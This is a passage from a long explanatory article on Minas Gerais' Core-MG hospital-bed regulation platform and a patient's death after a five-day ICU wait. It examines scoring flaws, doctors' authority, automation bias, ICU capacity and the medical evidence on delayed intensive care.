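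With credit for waiting, our patient has 8.8 points after two days and goes ahead of a newcomer with 8.5, who may be sicker. A small credit mainly settles near-ties, while a large one makes the list first come, first served. If Core-MG gave no credit for waiting and Molina's score stayed at 6.8, new patients could have overtaken her as easily on the fourth day as on the first.

### How a score can be too low

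The simplest cause is old data. If the hospital had sent only the invented patient's first results, the SOFA total would have stayed at 10 while the patient's condition worsened to a score of 16. A hospital that sent only the required 12-hourly updates could leave the score half a day out of date, which is a long time in septic shock.

Missing data can have the same effect. A small hospital may be unable to measure oxygen in arterial blood, or may have to send other tests to an outside laboratory. If a rule treats missing results as normal, the invented patient loses 4 of the first 10 points when the platelet and bilirubin results are absent. The São Paulo sheet gives one point for a missing item, which reduces the loss, but a patient whose result would have been very abnormal still gets too few points. Core-MG's mandatory fields may prevent blanks, but they can also delay the request until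 a result arrives, or encourage a busy doctor to enter a guess.

A wrong first diagnosis can also distort the priority score. The diagnosis entered at the start may determine which of Core-MG's care protocols applies, and therefore which questions are on the form. For suspected gallstones like Molina's, it would make sense for the form to cover pain, fever and bilirubin, but it might give little weight to weak breathing or failing circulation. If the diagnosis changes and nobody opens a new form, later results may go into a calculation meant for a different illness. It is not known which protocol the hospital used for Molina or whether the protocol changed.

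Some illnesses are dangerous before the usual measurements show it. One is botulism, which doctors were reportedly still investigating after Molina's death, although nobody has confirmed that she had it. The paralysis can reach the breathing muscles while the patient is fully alert and has normal kidneys and platelets. Such a patient would get few SOFA points until their oxygen levels fell, and by then they might need a ventilator immediately. Younger adults with sepsis may likewise keep up their blood pressure for some time before it drops quickly. An experienced doctor at the bedside may notice that such a patient looks worse than the measurements indicate, but a formula can use that impression only if it has an input for it.

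Severity levels can also cap a patient's score. Agência Minas' *Central que salva vidas* reported in 2024 that regulating doctors using SUSfácil sorted patients into three levels of severity, and CFM uses five priority levels for ICU admission. A designer can combine levels with points so that the level sets a range and test results only move the patient within it. Suppose the middle level covers scores from 4 to 6.9. A patient at that level could get worse on every test and never reach 7 until a person or another rule changed the level. This would fit Furtado's account of a severity level that did not change as results came in, but the account would fit equally well if nobody had entered the results.

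A patient with a correct score can still be too far down the list if other hospitals exaggerate how sick their patients are. Checking Molina's record alone would not reveal this.

A scoring rule can also disadvantage a whole group of patients even when every entry is accurate. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns liver transplants in the United Kingdom. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, began offering most livers from brain-dead adult donors according to a national Transplant Benefit Score. A computer uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor to estimate how long each patient would live over the next five years with the transplant and without it. The score is the difference between the two estimates, and the liver is normally offered first to the patient with the highest score.

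The five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. A transplant may give a 30-year-old several more decades and a 65-year-old perhaps fifteen years, but the score counts at most five years for either. The model also predicts that younger patients will survive longer without a transplant, which makes their need look smaller. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

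In a 2024 study in The Lancet Healthy Longevity, Attia and colleagues used records from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh and simulated patients, and found that the score ranked younger adults below older ones with liver disease of similar severity. They also acknowledged that after the scheme was introduced, a larger share of livers had gone to older patients, death rates on the waiting list had become more equal across age groups, and fewer patients had died in the short term while waiting. The argument is therefore partly about values, since a rule can reduce deaths on the list and still deny young patients the years of life they stood to gain. At the end of 2024, NHS Blood and Transplant was still using the score, and the dispute over age was unresolved.

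Nothing public suggests that Core-MG uses age at all, let alone counts it against younger patients, so the British case is not evidence that Molina lost priority because she was 32. But NHS Blood and Transplant had published its formula, so outside doctors could enter patients of different ages and compare the results. Doctors in Minas Gerais could do the same for a 32-year-old with suspected gallstones who goes into septic shock if they had Core-MG's formula.

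## Whether doctors or the score decide

The dispute confuses three powers: entering the clinical facts, changing the score, and choosing which patient gets a free bed. The state's assurance that regulating doctors reassess every request and Furtado's complaint about bedside doctors could therefore both be true. A regulating doctor who can overrule Core-MG's score can correct a mistake without knowing its formula.

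The most detailed public account of who does what under Core-MG is SES-MG's *Resolução SES/MG Nº 11.565 de 17 de agosto de 2026* (2026), which opened an internal competition for regulating doctors and their coordinators. It lists 16 duties for the regulating doctor on shift, none of which mentions a score. The department issued it about ten weeks after Molina's death, so it is only indirect evidence of how the centre worked in June.

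### Entering the clinical facts

The requesting hospital kept this power, as its staff fill in Core-MG's mandatory fields. Bruna Valadares, a nurse on the internal bed team of a hospital in Juiz de Fora, told Agência Minas that the centre can see from this data which patient needs priority at a given moment. If she is right, bedside doctors influence the ranking mainly through the form.

But SUSfácil had a field for the hospital's own view of severity. If Core-MG dropped it, treating doctors could still report the facts of a case but could no longer classify its severity.

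Treating doctors can still make their case when the centre asks them for more information. The August resolution requires the regulating doctor to ask for it whenever it is needed to understand a request and prioritise it correctly. Agência Minas reported in 2024 that under SUSfácil, each time a request was sent back for missing information, the delay could be two hours, four hours or more.

### Changing the score

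Bedside doctors did not have the final say on severity before May 2026 either, because a regulating doctor could change the level they had entered in SUSfácil. The centre's other staff could only view it. According to SES-MG's manual, changes were meant to make the level match the clinical data the hospital had described. Furtado's word "lost" is therefore too strong if it refers to the final decision, though it may be accurate for the initial one.

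It is less clear what regulating doctors can do to a Core-MG score. The state says they reassess each request by clinical criteria, severity, the type of care needed and the availability of suitable beds. "Reassess" could mean that the doctor enters a new score. It could also mean that the doctor leaves the score as it is and places the patient out of order, in which case a score of 6.8 might not delay the patient. Or the doctor might check the request and leave the order unchanged, and then the family would be right in substance even though a doctor had read every file.

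The August duties give some support to each reading. The duty to ask for information to ensure "correct prioritisation" makes little sense if the doctor has no influence over priority. Yet the same doctor must "rigorously" follow the institution's protocols and base decisions on them. If one of those protocols requires staff to work down the list by score, a doctor who departs from it is breaking a duty. Doctors must also report any error in the computer system to their superior at once and avoid acting on their own without technical support. This rule seems to be aimed at outages and security problems, but a cautious doctor might apply it to a score that looked wrong.

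Even a regulating doctor with full power to edit the score works from the same form that Core-MG uses to calculate it. If the blood pressure is on the form, the doctor can see when the formula gives too little weight to failing circulation. But the doctor can't tell that the reading is twelve hours old without noticing the time or calling the hospital.

There is also some doubt about whether a doctor reviewed every request. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* reports that Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, acknowledged at the state legislature's hearing on 1 July that staff without university-level training had carried out work related to regulation. She said this was not the department's current model. The article does not give the dates or the tasks. Such staff had always searched for beds under a doctor's supervision, so her statement does not prove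 that anyone unqualified judged how ill a patient was. But it makes the state's claim that doctors reviewed "each request" harder to accept without records.

Federal policy gives the states some discretion. Ministério da Saúde's *Portaria GM/MS Nº 9.262, de 30 de dezembro de 2025* (2025), the national policy on regulation, defines a regulator as a health professional with a degree, which could be a nurse. Minas Gerais says that doctors do the reassessment, which is more than the definition requires. The policy also counts publishing the criteria for priority as part of transparency. The state appears to fall short of this, because it has not published how the score works.

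### Choosing the patient for the bed

The regulating doctor on shift decides which available resource best suits each case, where the patient goes and how they travel, though the receiving hospital can still refuse. The August list does not expressly give this doctor the job of choosing between two patients who need the same bed. The nearest equivalent is a duty of the state coordinator, a more senior doctor who takes "strategic decisions" on resources, beds and priorities when necessary.

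If no one routinely compares patients, the order of the list may decide who gets a bed first. A doctor who works down the list and finds a suitable bed for each patient makes a medical decision about every one, but never considers whether the patient with a score of 6.8 needed the bed more than the patient with 6.9. This is an inference from the written duties, and the centre's daily practice may differ.

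The doctor on shift also has limited freedom to go around the queue. Under the August resolution, "the competent authority" must authorise sending a patient to a full hospital by *vaga zero*, and the state coordinator on duty must approve buying a private bed. The doctor can start requisitioning a bed for a patient in imminent danger. In SUSfácil, regulating doctors could order a *vaga zero* themselves. If the newer limits already applied in June, a regulating doctor convinced that Molina was dying might have needed a superior's consent to move her out of turn. In that case, the doctor would have lost autonomy to another doctor rather than to software.

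### How much time a review allows

The state says Core-MG received an average of about 4,500 requests a day in its first month, up from 2,500 under SUSfácil. To give each request as much time as before, the centre would have needed 80% more doctors' hours. In October 2025 and again in March 2026, Baccheretti promised more regulating doctors, but the recruitment round reported in Agência Minas' *Secretaria de Saúde divulga resultado final do Processo Seletivo Interno* had only three immediate posts.

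The number of doctors on duty is not public. For any assumed number, the average time available is

minutes per request = 1,440 × doctors on duty ÷ requests per day,

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The August resolution sets a 24-hour working week for doctors on shift, so it takes seven of them to keep one on duty at all times. An older recruitment drive, in Agência Minas' *Secretaria de Saúde tem mais de 40 vagas abertas para médicos*, offered 42 places across the state, including the reserve list. A workforce of 42 could keep six on duty. Thirteen on duty would be one for each of the old regional centres.

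The table shows the result for those two assumptions and two more generous ones. The lower volume, 3,013 requests a day, is the average that Agência Minas gave for the platform's first days.

| Doctors on duty | Doctors employed | Minutes each at 3,013 requests a day | Minutes each at 4,500 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 13 | 91 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 26 | 182 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
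| 40 | 280 | 19.1 | 12.8 |

These figures are probably too high for a given number of doctors. They are based on everyone on duty reading requests without a break, but the resolution provides for rest periods and also has the same doctors arrange transport and call hospitals. They also include only one reading per patient, and a patient who waits for days needs several. However, some cities have had regulation centres with their own doctors, who may do part of the work.

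Reviews may already have been short in 2024, when the Belo Horizonte regional centre handled about 1,000 requests in a 24-hour shift. That is one every 86 seconds across the whole centre, but the number of doctors sharing the work is unstated.

Doctors also need not give every request the average time. In 2023, 79,143 of the state's more than 1.3 million admission requests were for ICU beds, about 6%. At that rate, 4,500 requests a day would include some 270 for intensive care. Spending 15 minutes on each of those would take 67.5 hours of doctors' time a day, or just under three doctors working round the clock. With six on duty, that would leave about one minute for every other request. So even a thinly staffed centre could have reviewed Molina's request properly once the hospital had marked it as an ICU case, if it put such cases first. A rushed review is more dangerous for a patient whose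 hospital has not yet asked for intensive care, as may have been true of Molina when the diagnosis was still gallstones.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

A doctor with enough time and full authority may still follow a wrong score. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over other evidence. Recent experiments have found it in doctors, though its size varies a good deal with the task.

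Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with planted errors on three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

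An older and larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. It had 457 American hospital clinicians diagnose the cause of acute breathing failure in written cases. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding an explanation of what the model had relied on made little difference, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the baseline. Showing regulating doctors how Core-MG reached a 6.8 might therefore be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

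Time pressure is more relevant to a regulation centre, and the evidence on it is milder. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

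Good advice can also help doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic cases. They averaged 75% with conventional reference materials, 85% when they saw an AI's opinion before forming their own, and 82% when they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. A regulating doctor who sees Core-MG's classification first will therefore not necessarily do worse, at least when the classification is usually right.

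None of these experiments involved a queue. Participants could judge each case separately, whereas a regulating doctor who raises one patient's score pushes others down the list and may have to justify the change. That could make doctors more reluctant to intervene than the experiments suggest. The experiments are still evidence against treating a doctor's review as proof that a wrong score would have been corrected, and against assuming that doctors simply follow the score. When the specialists in the pathology study had been right, bad advice usually did not change their minds.

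### The medical council's rules

The Federal Council of Medicine's professional rules also cover doctors who work at regulation centres. The council published its rules on AI, Resolution 2.454, on 27 February 2026, and they took effect 180 days later, in late August. They allow AI to support a medical decision, but the doctor remains responsible for the decision and may reject the system's recommendation. Doctors must also note in the patient's record that they used AI to support a decision.

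The resolution was not yet in force when Molina died, and it would cover her score only if Core-MG's ranking counts as AI. The Code of Medical Ethics, in force since April 2019, did apply. It forbids doctors to give up their professional freedom or to accept restrictions that could harm their work. A regulating doctor who believed a score was dangerously low could therefore not have used the platform as an excuse, although the code does not provide a way to change the score.

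A separate rule, Resolution 2.156, has governed admission to intensive care since November 2016. The doctor who asks for an ICU place must justify the request in the patient's record, and the intensive care doctor decides whether to admit the patient. The highest of the rule's five priority levels is for patients who need life support, have a high chance of recovery and have no limits on their treatment. The second is for patients with no such limits who need close monitoring because they may need life support at any moment.

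A 32-year-old in septic shock who needed drugs to maintain her blood pressure would normally be priority 1. Before she needed those drugs, she could have been priority 2 if she was deteriorating fast. No published account gives the level her doctors recorded, if they recorded one. If they wrote "priority 1" and Core-MG still gave her a 6.8, the family would have a doctor's judgement, made at the time, to set against the score. The levels cannot settle every dispute, because several patients may be priority 1 on the same night, and CFM's rule does not set an order among them when their scores differ by a fraction of a point.

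### The records that would settle it

The first record to look for is the history of Molina's score, with the time of each calculation and the data behind it. Comparing it with the hospital's updates would show whether the score changed as she got worse. If the score rose well above 6.8 before 6 June, the family had seen only part of that history.

If Core-MG has the audit trail described in FUNPEC's specification, that trail would show whether anyone tried to change the score. SUSfácil already recorded every user's actions so that the state could hold users accountable. A successful edit by a regulating doctor would disprove the claim that nobody could correct the platform. The best evidence for the family would be a record of a treating doctor's rejected attempt, but many systems save only the changes they accept. If Core-MG does the same, evidence of an attempt would have to come from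 chat messages, phone records and notes in the hospital's own file.

The regulating doctors' notes matter as much as the score. They should show who opened the request, when, what they asked the hospital, and why they kept or changed her priority. Several dated entries with clinical reasons would support the state's description of a real reassessment. A single click a minute after the request arrived would fit the words "each request is reassessed" but would be weak evidence that a doctor had reconsidered her case. If no doctor's name appeared, the state's description would be false for this patient.

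Finally, the centre should have a list of the hospitals it approached, with the time and reason for each refusal. If it began asking hospitals to admit Molina on the first day and they refused for lack of an ICU bed, her score did not cause the delay. If it first asked only on 6 June, refusals cannot explain the delay before then, and a low place in the queue would be the obvious explanation to check.

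## Whether an earlier ICU bed would have saved her

The score caused Molina's death only if a higher one would have brought her an ICU bed sooner and the earlier bed would have saved her. Both are uncertain, so the score's expected effect on her survival is the chance of an earlier bed multiplied by the benefit of that bed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct score had a 70% chance of bringing a bed two days earlier, and that those two days would have raised her chance of survival by 40 percentage points. The wrong score would then have lowered her chance of survival by 0.7 × 40 = 28 percentage points on average.

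### Beds and requests

The Southeast health region, centred on Juiz de Fora, appears to have had 276 adult ICU beds for about 1.6 million people in April 2024, according to SES-MG's *Monitoramento PDR Macro Sudeste* (2024). That is 1.7 beds per 10,000 people. CIJMG (2023), a research centre within the state's court system, cites a recommended range of 1 to 3, so the region's bed count was not obviously too low.

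The SUS had a national average of 24.87 ICU beds per 100,000 people, compared with 17 in the region. The news site O Jacaré (2024) took the national average from Brazil's intensive care association, which put private care at 69.28. Part of the gap between the regional and national figures may come from how they were calculated, since the regional figure counts only adult beds and divides them by the whole population, while the association divides by the people who depend on the SUS.

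Beds were also unevenly spread within the region. Juiz de Fora had 146 of the 276, and SES-MG's *Monitoramento PDR Micro Juiz de Fora* compares them with a population of 592,694 in the city and the towns closest to it, which gives about 25 beds per 100,000 people. The remaining million people had about 13 per 100,000 in their own towns. They can also use Juiz de Fora's beds, but the city's hospitals serve more than 200 municipalities, according to Secretaria Municipal de Saúde de Juiz de Fora's *Relatório Detalhado do Quadrimestre Anterior* (2025). CIJMG points out that some beds on any official list may be out of use because the hospital lacks staff or equipment.

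Hospitals in Minas Gerais made 79,143 ICU requests in 2023, or about 217 a day. Agência Minas gives a ten-year total of 658,823, so 2023 was about 20% above the annual average for the decade. The state's figures for June 2026 cover all admission requests and do not show how many were for intensive care.

These numbers alone do not prove a shortage. The Southeast region has about 8% of the state's 20.5 million people, so its share of the requests would be roughly 17 a day. If each patient stayed five days, they would fill about 85 of the 276 beds. Other patients fill the rest, including those admitted through a hospital's own emergency department or after surgery.

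Occupancy is a better guide. Agência Minas reported that the adult ICU at Júlia Kubitschek, a public hospital in Belo Horizonte, was on average more than 95% full in 2025, with typical stays of four to five days. In a ten-bed unit, 95% occupancy leaves an average of half a bed empty. The high occupancy in 2025 predates Core-MG, so the new platform cannot explain it. But the figure covers only one hospital, in another region, and no comparable figure is public for Juiz de Fora in the first week of June 2026.

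### The unfinished hospital in Juiz de Fora

A 2024 lawsuit shows that the region's hospital problems are older than the platform. State prosecutors sued Minas Gerais that September to make it restart and finish the Juiz de Fora regional hospital, according to CIJMG's *Governança Judicial em Litígios Estruturais* (2026). TJMG's *Termo de Cooperação Técnica nº 005/2025* (2025), an agreement between the judge in the case and the court's research centre, also names the city as a plaintiff. The city's June 2026 suit over Core-MG is a separate case.

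The hospital belonged to a programme that the state launched in 2007 and 2008. The state and the city signed at least three funding agreements, worth about R$75 million. Prosecutors say that investment stopped in 2017 and that the empty building then decayed. In June 2022 the state agreed to take over the site and finish the work. The prosecutors sued because they believed the parties had not fully carried out that agreement.

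The state replied that engineers had found serious weaknesses in the structure, and proposed to spend about R$150 million on other health services in the region. *Problemas estruturais graves impedem retomada de obras do Hospital Regional* (Agência Minas, 2024) describes one option, which was to help expand the federal university hospital in Juiz de Fora, where 40 adult ICU beds were planned. The article also says that the state had helped fund ten adult ICU beds at João Penido, another hospital in the city.

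In December 2025 the state and the city agreed on a new emergency hospital instead. Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas repassa cerca de R$ 5 milhões* (2026) reports that the first payment was for architectural plans, which the city had yet to commission. This was five months before Molina fell ill.

The suit is good evidence of a long-standing lack of hospital capacity, and the state's health secretary partly conceded the point. In Agência Minas' *Governo do Estado reforça, em audiência pública, compromisso com destinação de recursos*, Baccheretti called the existing emergency hospital too small for the city and said the region had problems with highly specialised care. But he singled out cardiology, and the court documents do not specify how many ICU beds the region lacked and cannot show that there was no bed for Molina.

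### Why a free bed may not be suitable

Adult ICUs in Minas Gerais take patients aged 18 and over, and sometimes from 15, so an empty children's bed would not have helped Molina, who was 32. Hospitals can also reserve beds for people with severe respiratory infections, but SES-MG's *Nota Técnica nº 1/SES/SUBRAS-SPAH/2026* (2026) allows this for ICU beds only after the state declares an emergency. No account of Molina's case mentions beds reserved in this way.

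The hospital must also be able to treat the patient's illness. Monteiro, the regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte, gave Agência Minas the example of a patient with kidney failure, who needs a hospital that offers dialysis. If a gallstone was blocking Molina's bile duct, she needed a hospital that could drain the duct, and if her kidneys were failing too, the hospital also had to offer dialysis. If her diagnosis changed, a bed that suited her on 3 June could be unsuitable on 5 June.

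Even so, a suitable bed probably opened somewhere in the state during those four days. At the 2023 rate, hospitals would have made about 870 ICU requests in that time, nearly 70 of them in the Southeast region. If only half of those patients got a bed, the state placed more than 400 people in intensive care while Molina waited. Many of the beds would have been for children, too far away or in hospitals without the right services, but probably not all. A patient at the top of the list would therefore probably have got a bed before 6 June, if the hospital had asked for one early enough and she was fit to travel.

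This weakens the state's explanation but doesn't refute it. A shortage makes some patients wait, and the ranking helps determine which ones. But a higher score for Molina would have delayed another patient, who may have been sicker.

### From a gallstone to septic shock

No published account identifies the infection behind Molina's septic shock. Her suspected gallstones suggest one possible source.

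The gallbladder stores bile, a digestive fluid from the liver, and releases it into the gut through the bile duct. A stone stuck in the duct stops the flow. Bacteria multiply in the trapped bile, causing an infection called cholangitis, and the rising pressure pushes the bacteria and their toxins into the bloodstream. Cholangitis often begins with fever, pain and yellow skin, and can lead to septic shock within a day.

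Gallstones can cause shock in other ways. A stone that blocks the gallbladder's outlet makes the organ swell, and its wall may die and burst. A stone at the lower end of the bile duct can inflame the pancreas, and this inflammation can make several organs fail even without an infection.

A patient with cholangitis and septic shock needs antibiotics, support for the failing organs, and drainage of the infected bile. The usual drainage method is ERCP (endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography). A specialist passes a flexible tube through the mouth to the opening of the bile duct, then removes the stone or inserts a small tube so that bile can flow past it. A radiologist can also drain the duct through the skin. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's 2019 guideline recommends drainage within 12 hours for patients in septic shock and within 48 to 72 hours for moderate cases.

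Constantine Karvellas and colleagues (2016) studied this group of patients in *The impact of delayed biliary decompression and anti-microbial therapy in 260 patients with cholangitis-associated septic shock*. Of the 260, 37% died. Patients who had drainage more than 12 hours after shock began had about 3.4 times the odds of death, after adjustment for other differences. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 10.3.

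A small hospital can start much of the treatment while the patient waits for a transfer. It can usually give antibiotics, fluids and oxygen, run basic blood tests, and begin a drug to raise blood pressure. Agência Minas reported that São João Nepomuceno had received a CT scanner by May 2024, but not where it went or whether it was working. ERCP, emergency dialysis and several days on a ventilator normally require a larger hospital.

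Antibiotics are especially urgent. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017), Christopher Seymour and colleagues analysed 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State and found that each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death. If the hospital in São João Nepomuceno gave Molina the right antibiotics early, she had already received some of the benefit of intensive care. If it gave them late, or the bacteria were resistant, an ICU bed would not have reversed the delay in effective treatment.

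Molina may also have needed her bile duct unblocked more urgently than she needed an ICU bed. Intensive care keeps organs working but does not clear a blockage. If she had cholangitis, a transfer on 2 or 3 June to an ordinary ward in a hospital that could unblock the duct by ERCP might have prevented the shock. An ICU bed on 4 June in a hospital without ERCP might only have gained her some time. The most harmful delay could then have come before anyone requested intensive care, when her ICU ranking was irrelevant.

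### The possibility of botulism

Doctors were reportedly still investigating botulism when Gizmodo covered the case, and no published account gives a final finding. According to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Informe Técnico* (2026), the disease first paralyses the nerves of the head, which control the eyes, face and swallowing, and the paralysis may then spread to the rest of the body. It can also begin with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, so an early case could look like gallbladder trouble.

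Botulism does not normally cause septic shock directly. But a patient who cannot swallow or cough properly may breathe in saliva or food and develop pneumonia, which can lead to sepsis, so both diagnoses could be right.

If she had botulism, the argument that an earlier ICU bed could have saved her is stronger. Patients can recover fully if a ventilator breathes for them until their nerves heal, and most survive with good care. They also need antitoxin, which works best early because it stops the paralysis from spreading but does not reverse it. A bed alone would not have been enough, because someone would also have had to suspect botulism, which is very rare.

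### Studies of ICU delay

The closest Brazilian evidence is *Impact of delayed admission to intensive care units on mortality of critically ill patients* (2011), by Lucienne Cardoso and colleagues. They followed the 401 adults who entered the ICU of a university hospital in southern Brazil in 2005. Beds were free for 125 patients, who were admitted at once, while the other 276 had to wait. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity and other factors, each hour of waiting was associated with a 1.5% higher rate of death in the ICU. They attributed 30% of the risk of death to delay, with a confidence interval from 11% to 45%.

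A much larger American study also found a higher death rate among patients who waited longer for intensive care. Donald Chalfin and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of delayed transfer of critically ill patients from the emergency department to the intensive care unit*, compared 1,036 patients who waited at least six hours with 49,286 who waited less. Of those who waited at least six hours, 17.4% died in hospital, compared with 12.9% of the others.

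Neither study randomly assigned patients to shorter or longer waits, so differences in how ill they were can bias the results in either direction. Doctors often rush the sickest patients into the ICU, which makes a short wait look dangerous. They may also delay admitting patients who are too unstable to move or whom they don't expect to survive, which makes a long wait look worse than it is. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences between patients.

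Cardoso and colleagues also included only patients who reached the ICU, so anyone who died in the queue is missing, and the study may understate the harm of waiting. The patients who survived a long wait may also have been unusually resilient. On the other hand, people who improved while waiting may no longer have needed the bed, which would leave a sicker group among the late arrivals. Molina would have counted in this study as a delayed admission who died in the ICU, but she would have been left out if she had died a few hours earlier, in São João Nepomuceno.

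Steve Harris and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid these problems in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care for deteriorating ward patients*. They treated the number of empty ICU beds in 48 British hospitals as a natural lottery, since a full unit does not make a patient more or less ill. Among patients whom the assessing clinicians had recommended for intensive care, admission within four hours lowered 90-day mortality by 16 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from 1 to 31 points, so the true benefit could be very small or very large. An ordinary adjusted comparison of the same hospitals' patients showed no clear difference, which suggests that such comparisons can miss a real benefit.

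Intensive care does not help everyone. *Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality Among Critically Ill Elderly Patients* (Bertrand Guidet and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in France that randomly assigned 24 hospitals either to promote ICU admission for patients aged 75 and over or to continue as usual. The hospitals that promoted admission admitted far more of these patients, but their death rate over six months was no lower. That result has little bearing on a 32-year-old, who would normally have a better chance of recovery.

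Reaching an ICU also did not guarantee survival. Flávia Machado and colleagues (2017), in *The epidemiology of sepsis in Brazilian intensive care units*, surveyed 227 units and found that about 56% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. This figure is not an estimate of Molina's risk, because it covers sepsis of every kind and many of the patients were much older than she was.

### Why the hourly risk does not add up over five days

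Cardoso and colleagues' 1.5% is an increase in the rate of dying for each hour of waiting, so it compounds. If it applied to every hour of Molina's reported five-day wait, her rate of dying would have risen about sixfold (1.015^120 ≈ 6). Simply adding 1.5% for each of the 120 hours gives 180%, which cannot be a probability of death.

A sixfold rate does not mean a sixfold risk either. If a patient admitted at once has a 30% risk of death and the delay multiplies the rate by *k*, the new risk is

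1 − (1 − 0.30)^*k*.

The table applies this formula to the study's main estimate and to both ends of its confidence interval. The 30% starting risk is invented.

| Increase in the death rate per hour | Multiplier after 120 hours | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2.1 | 52% |
| 1.5% | 6.0 | 88% |
| 2.3% | 15.3 | over 99% |

A small uncertainty about the harm of one hour's wait becomes a large one over five days. The calculation also treats every hour as equally harmful, but an hour with suspected gallstones and normal blood pressure is much less dangerous than an hour in untreated shock. Molina may not have needed intensive care for all 120 hours. The harm also depends on what care the first hospital could give her while she waited.

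The 30% that Cardoso and colleagues attributed to delay is also hard to apply to Molina. It is an average across patients with many illnesses in one hospital, so it does not mean that she had a 30% chance of being saved.

Molina's death within hours of arrival could mean that she came too late for treatment that would have worked two days earlier, or that her illness was already beyond treatment when the hospital first asked for an ICU bed. The long flight could also have made her worse. Her age and the possibility of a treatable cause make it more likely that she came too late. A lost chance of survival may matter in court even if nobody can prove that she would have lived. To estimate that chance, a medical expert would need to know when her blood pressure first fell, when she received antibiotics, what the scans and blood cultures showed, and whether anyone drained the source of the infection.

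## What is known about Core-MG's results across the state

Even if Core-MG failed Molina, it could have helped more patients than it harmed. The State Health Department says that waits became shorter and deaths fell by 36% in the platform's first month. These are the only public statewide results. They come from three short articles by the state's own news agency, none of which includes the department's methods.

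### Requests and admissions

On 2 June, two weeks after the launch, Agência Minas published the first figures. Hospitals had made an average of 2,562 requests a day under SUSfácil and were now making 3,013, a rise of 17.6%. Regulated admissions had risen 6.1%, from 1,929 a day to 2,047. Admissions per 100 requests fell from 75 to 68, and the daily gap between requests and admissions grew from 633 to 966.

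The new admissions figure also includes patients whom the department moved from SUSfácil. If the department counted their requests under the old platform, fewer than 68% of the new requests led to an admission.

A request that does not end in a regulated admission is not always an unmet need. The patient may recover, die, or get a bed in the hospital where they already are, and staff new to a platform may enter someone twice. Admissions also lag behind requests. The drop from 75 to 68 is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that fewer sick people got beds. If both platforms counted admissions the same way, 118 more people were admitted each day.

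By 19 June the department was reporting about 4,500 requests a day, averaged over the first month. If the first ten days averaged 3,013, the remaining three weeks must have averaged about 5,200, twice the level under SUSfácil. The number of people needing a hospital bed does not normally double in a month. Hospitals may have been entering cases they used to arrange by telephone, or entering the same patient repeatedly. The department may also have been counting more kinds of request. Renan Guimarães, the under-secretary for access to health services, told Agência Minas in October 2025 that the state wanted to regulate planned and outpatient care as well as urgent cases.

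The starting point of about 2,500 a day also looks low. The table compares it with daily averages calculated from the state's annual totals.

| Period | Platform | Daily average | What the state counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SUSfácil | about 3,560 | Admission requests |
| 2024 | SUSfácil | about 3,000 | Patients regulated |
| Before the switch, dates not given | SUSfácil | 2,562 | Requests |
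| First days after 19 May 2026 | Core-MG | 3,013 | Requests |
| First month | Core-MG | about 4,500 | Requests |

Compared with 2023, the first month's volume was up by 26%, not 80%, and the volume in the first days was down by 15%. Demand may have fallen between 2023 and early 2026, but in October 2025 the department cited an increase in requests as a reason for replacing SUSfácil, so it is more likely that the totals cover different things.

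The figure of 120,000 patients has a similar problem, because Agência Minas described it in two ways. On 19 June it wrote that Core-MG had followed and regulated the admission of more than 120,000 people, but five days later it wrote only that Core-MG had followed more than 120,000 patients. Admitting 120,000 people in a month would mean about 3,870 admissions a day, almost double the figure of 2,047 from the start of June. The second wording is easier to believe, since 4,500 requests a day add up to about 140,000 in a month and some patients have more than one request. Neither article gives a new daily figure for admissions, so it is unclear whether the share of requests that led to admission recovered.

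### Waiting times

Fábio Baccheretti, the health secretary, presented the first month's results to the state assembly on 23 June. He reported that the average time in the "regulation queue" had fallen by 45%, from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes.

This average probably covers only the first stage of a patient's wait, which Core-MG times separately. A request could leave the first queue after 90 minutes, and the patient could still wait days for a hospital to accept them. The average is therefore consistent with Molina's reported five-day wait and does not refute her family's complaint.

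Even for that first stage, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In queueing theory, Little's law gives the average number of requests in a queue as the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they wait. Applied to the state's figures, it gives

SUSfácil: 2,500 × 2.75 ÷ 24 ≈ 286 requests

Core-MG: 4,500 × 1.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 281 requests.

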